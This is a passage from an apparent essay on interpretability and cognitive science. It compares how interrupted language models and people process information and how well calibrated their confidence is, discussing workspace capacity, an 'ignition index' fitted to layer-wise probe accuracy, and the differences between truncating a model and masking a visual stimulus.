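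The theory also predicts competition, because the workspace has limited capacity. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to copy a sentence while keeping two things in mind. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared together in the lens about as often as chance would predict. A concept and the answer to a sum appeared together in only 9% of cases, compared with 29% expected by chance. The answer to the sum appeared in 95% of trials when the model did not also have to hold a concept, and in 72% when it did. Dehaene and Naccache take this as evidence of limited capacity, but they consider it unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

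These results don't show that the graded states in early layers are calibrated probabilities. A share of 0.7 is a position between two vectors. A readout of that state would be calibrated if France were correct in 70% of the cases where the readout gave it 70%, but an artificial mixture of two countries has no correct answer. The image test would avoid this problem because even a faint picture of a cat has a correct answer. The same experiment could measure both how suddenly the state changes and whether confidence matches accuracy at each contrast.

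A sudden switch could even worsen calibration. If the state moves almost all the way to France when the input only slightly favours France, a readout of that state may show near certainty. The ambiguity might remain for some layers in the part of the state that changes later.

### How steep is a step?

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, tries to measure ignition with a single number. Rahbar trained probes at every layer of 12 models to recover information such as whether a sentence is grammatical, then fitted an S-shaped curve to their accuracy at layer ℓ:

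accuracy(ℓ) = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

Here ℓ₀ is the midpoint of the rise, and β, the index, is its steepness. The index averaged 130.0 for ordinary transformers and 68.7 for two versions of Mamba, a language model without attention. Rahbar argues that attention spreads information widely enough to produce sudden changes. When the labels were shuffled as a check on the method, leaving the probes nothing to learn, the average index fell from 113.1 to 11.8.

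The size of the index is hard to interpret because 116 of 504 fits (23%) reached Rahbar's upper limit of 300. Most of these came from heavily degraded inputs or very abrupt rises. Without them, the index averages 77.2 for ordinary transformers and 36.4 for Mamba, so the difference between the two kinds of model remains.

A more basic problem is that the probes exist only at whole layers. The rise from 10% to 90% of the range takes 4.39/β layers by Rahbar's formula, which is 0.03 of a layer when β is 130. Once β is above about 10, nearly all of the rise can fit between two neighbouring layers. It is then hard to distinguish a β of 70 from one of 130 using the data, and a few step-like fits can dominate an average.

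Rahbar made four predictions before collecting the data, and three failed. The index did not rise steadily with model size or with the clarity of the input. Huginn, a looped model that Rahbar expected to have the highest index, scored 111.0, below the average for ordinary transformers. Rahbar then measured Huginn across its repeated passes instead of its layers and got 234.8. Ignition may therefore happen across the passes, but Rahbar ran this analysis to explain a failed prediction, so the idea needs a new test.

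Even a precise index would measure something different from ignition in people. In the brain, the steep curve relates a response to the strength of a stimulus, but here it relates probe accuracy to depth. Suppose a probe detects nothing below layer 12, where its accuracy jumps to 60% for a poor input, 75% for a fair one and 90% for a clear one. The index would be very high because accuracy rises in a single step across the layers for every input, even though accuracy at layer 12 increases gradually with clarity. The mixed-country experiment is closer to the human one because it varies the input and tests for a sudden change at a fixed layer.

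### What keeps running after an interruption?

A person who hears the tone can still choose an answer and press a key, because the tone only shortens the time for recognition and the rest of the brain keeps working. Stopping a model after layer 14 also removes the later layers that turn its internal state into words. The researcher has to supply a readout instead, and the result depends partly on which readout they choose. Psychologists have a milder version of this problem, since their choice of rating scale can affect how gradual awareness appears.

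Forced answering is closer to the tone that signals people to respond, because it cuts off the written reasoning but leaves the whole network available to produce an answer. Both methods are imperfect because processing can continue after the interruption. Models sometimes continue reasoning inside the answer, and people may finish recognising a word in the few hundred milliseconds they have to respond. Giving people a deadline in advance is more like telling a model how many tokens it has left, because both allow a change of strategy.

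Researchers can measure directly whether a model's early confidence predicts its final output. They can save a reasoning trace at the cut, force an answer from one copy, and let another copy continue, repeating the continuation as often as necessary. They can study the same question in people only indirectly, because a person who has answered at the tone can't also complete that trial undisturbed. Speed-accuracy decomposition therefore has to estimate the quality of guesses from averages over many trials.

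Masking also adds a new image that competes with the picture, while truncation removes later steps and leaves the existing state intact. Masking could therefore lower accuracy by damaging what the brain had already processed, as well as by cutting processing short. Truncation lowers accuracy only by cutting processing short, apart from any errors in the readout.

The usual transformer has no close equivalent of a visual mask within a single pass. Because each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, a distracting token placed after a word can't change the states already computed for that word. It can only draw attention away from the word when the model processes later positions. Replacing words in the input, which Rahbar compares with visual masking, is more like showing a fainter picture, because it removes evidence from the start.

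### Layers, loops and time

Layer depth is a poor measure of time, even though layers run in a fixed order. An ordinary transformer uses the same number of layers for every token, however hard the question is, while people usually take longer over hard choices. To spend longer, the model has to write more tokens or, if it is a looped model, make more passes. Researchers have measured correlations between layers and reading times, but the idea that each layer corresponds to a moment of human processing is an interpretation. Rahbar lists using depth in place of time as a limitation of the index.

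Gurnee and colleagues point out that a transformer's processing runs along two dimensions, up the layers and along the text, while the brain uses recurrent activity for both. Attention can retrieve stored states from far back in the text, whereas human working memory holds little and fades within seconds. A model that recovers from an interruption might therefore lose less than a person would. The experiments on partial answers don't test this inference, which is based on architecture.

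Within a single pass, an ordinary transformer never sends signals back to earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this may matter less than it seems, because a stack of layers can imitate a loop. A network with 20 stacked copies of a block could do the same computation as a loop that runs that block 20 times. This is correct for up to 20 repetitions, but it shows only what a transformer could compute, and training may lead it to do something else.

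Dehaene and Naccache also accept that depth could stand in for time, but they emphasise that a model, unlike the brain, has no activity of its own when it has nothing to process. The brain's loops can keep a thought going without new input, while a model has to write tokens and read them back. This difference is clear from the design of the two systems, but it isn't enough to infer how well calibrated either one will be when interrupted.

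In *SATBench*, a network with recurrent connections modelled on the primate visual system was among the worst matches to the human speed-accuracy curves. A cascaded network without such connections matched them much better. Recurrence alone is evidently not enough to produce a human-like speed-accuracy tradeoff, though a different recurrent network might do better.

Loops also affect what happens after an answer. People can change their minds as they process late evidence, but a model stopped at layer 14 has no processing still running that could correct its answer. A reasoning model can similarly revise its answer in writing, as Qwen3-1.7B did when reasoning leaked into its answer about Caroline's age.

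### Confidence from different sources

When a readout gives a one-letter answer, its confidence comes from the same probabilities that select the answer. Human confidence has no such fixed formula. Psychologists have measured how response time and later evidence affect it, so the difference is supported by measurements as well as by how the two systems are built.

A model that states its confidence as a number after answering loses some of this simplicity. It produces the number in later runs, with its answer already in the text, so the number is more like a rating that a person gives after choosing. A probe adds another difference, because its estimate may use information that the model doesn't use for its own confidence.

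Interrupted models and people also seem to make different errors. Rushed people usually lose confidence, while the models that Joshi and colleagues tested became more overconfident shortly before the last layers. These findings come from different tasks and measures, so they don't show which is better calibrated when interrupted.

Dehaene and Naccache write that the model's confidence and its awareness of what it doesn't know still need to be studied in its verbalizable states. The closest result so far, from Gurnee and colleagues, concerns failure. They told a model to copy a sentence without thinking about a certain concept, and it rarely succeeded. Words beginning with "fail" reached the lens's top five in 93% of these trials, compared with 17% for the same model before its training as an assistant. These words never appeared when the model was told to think about the concept.

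Gurnee and colleagues have not shown that the failure causes these words, which might instead be a reaction to the instruction. Even if the failure does cause them, they would need to be tested against an answer key before being read as a probability of error.

Confidence can be calibrated even if it doesn't arise the way it does in people. How it arises matters more for predicting where calibration will fail. A person who treats speed as a sign of being right may be too sure of a fast mistake, while a model's readout may give too high a confidence because it decodes the format of an intermediate layer incorrectly.
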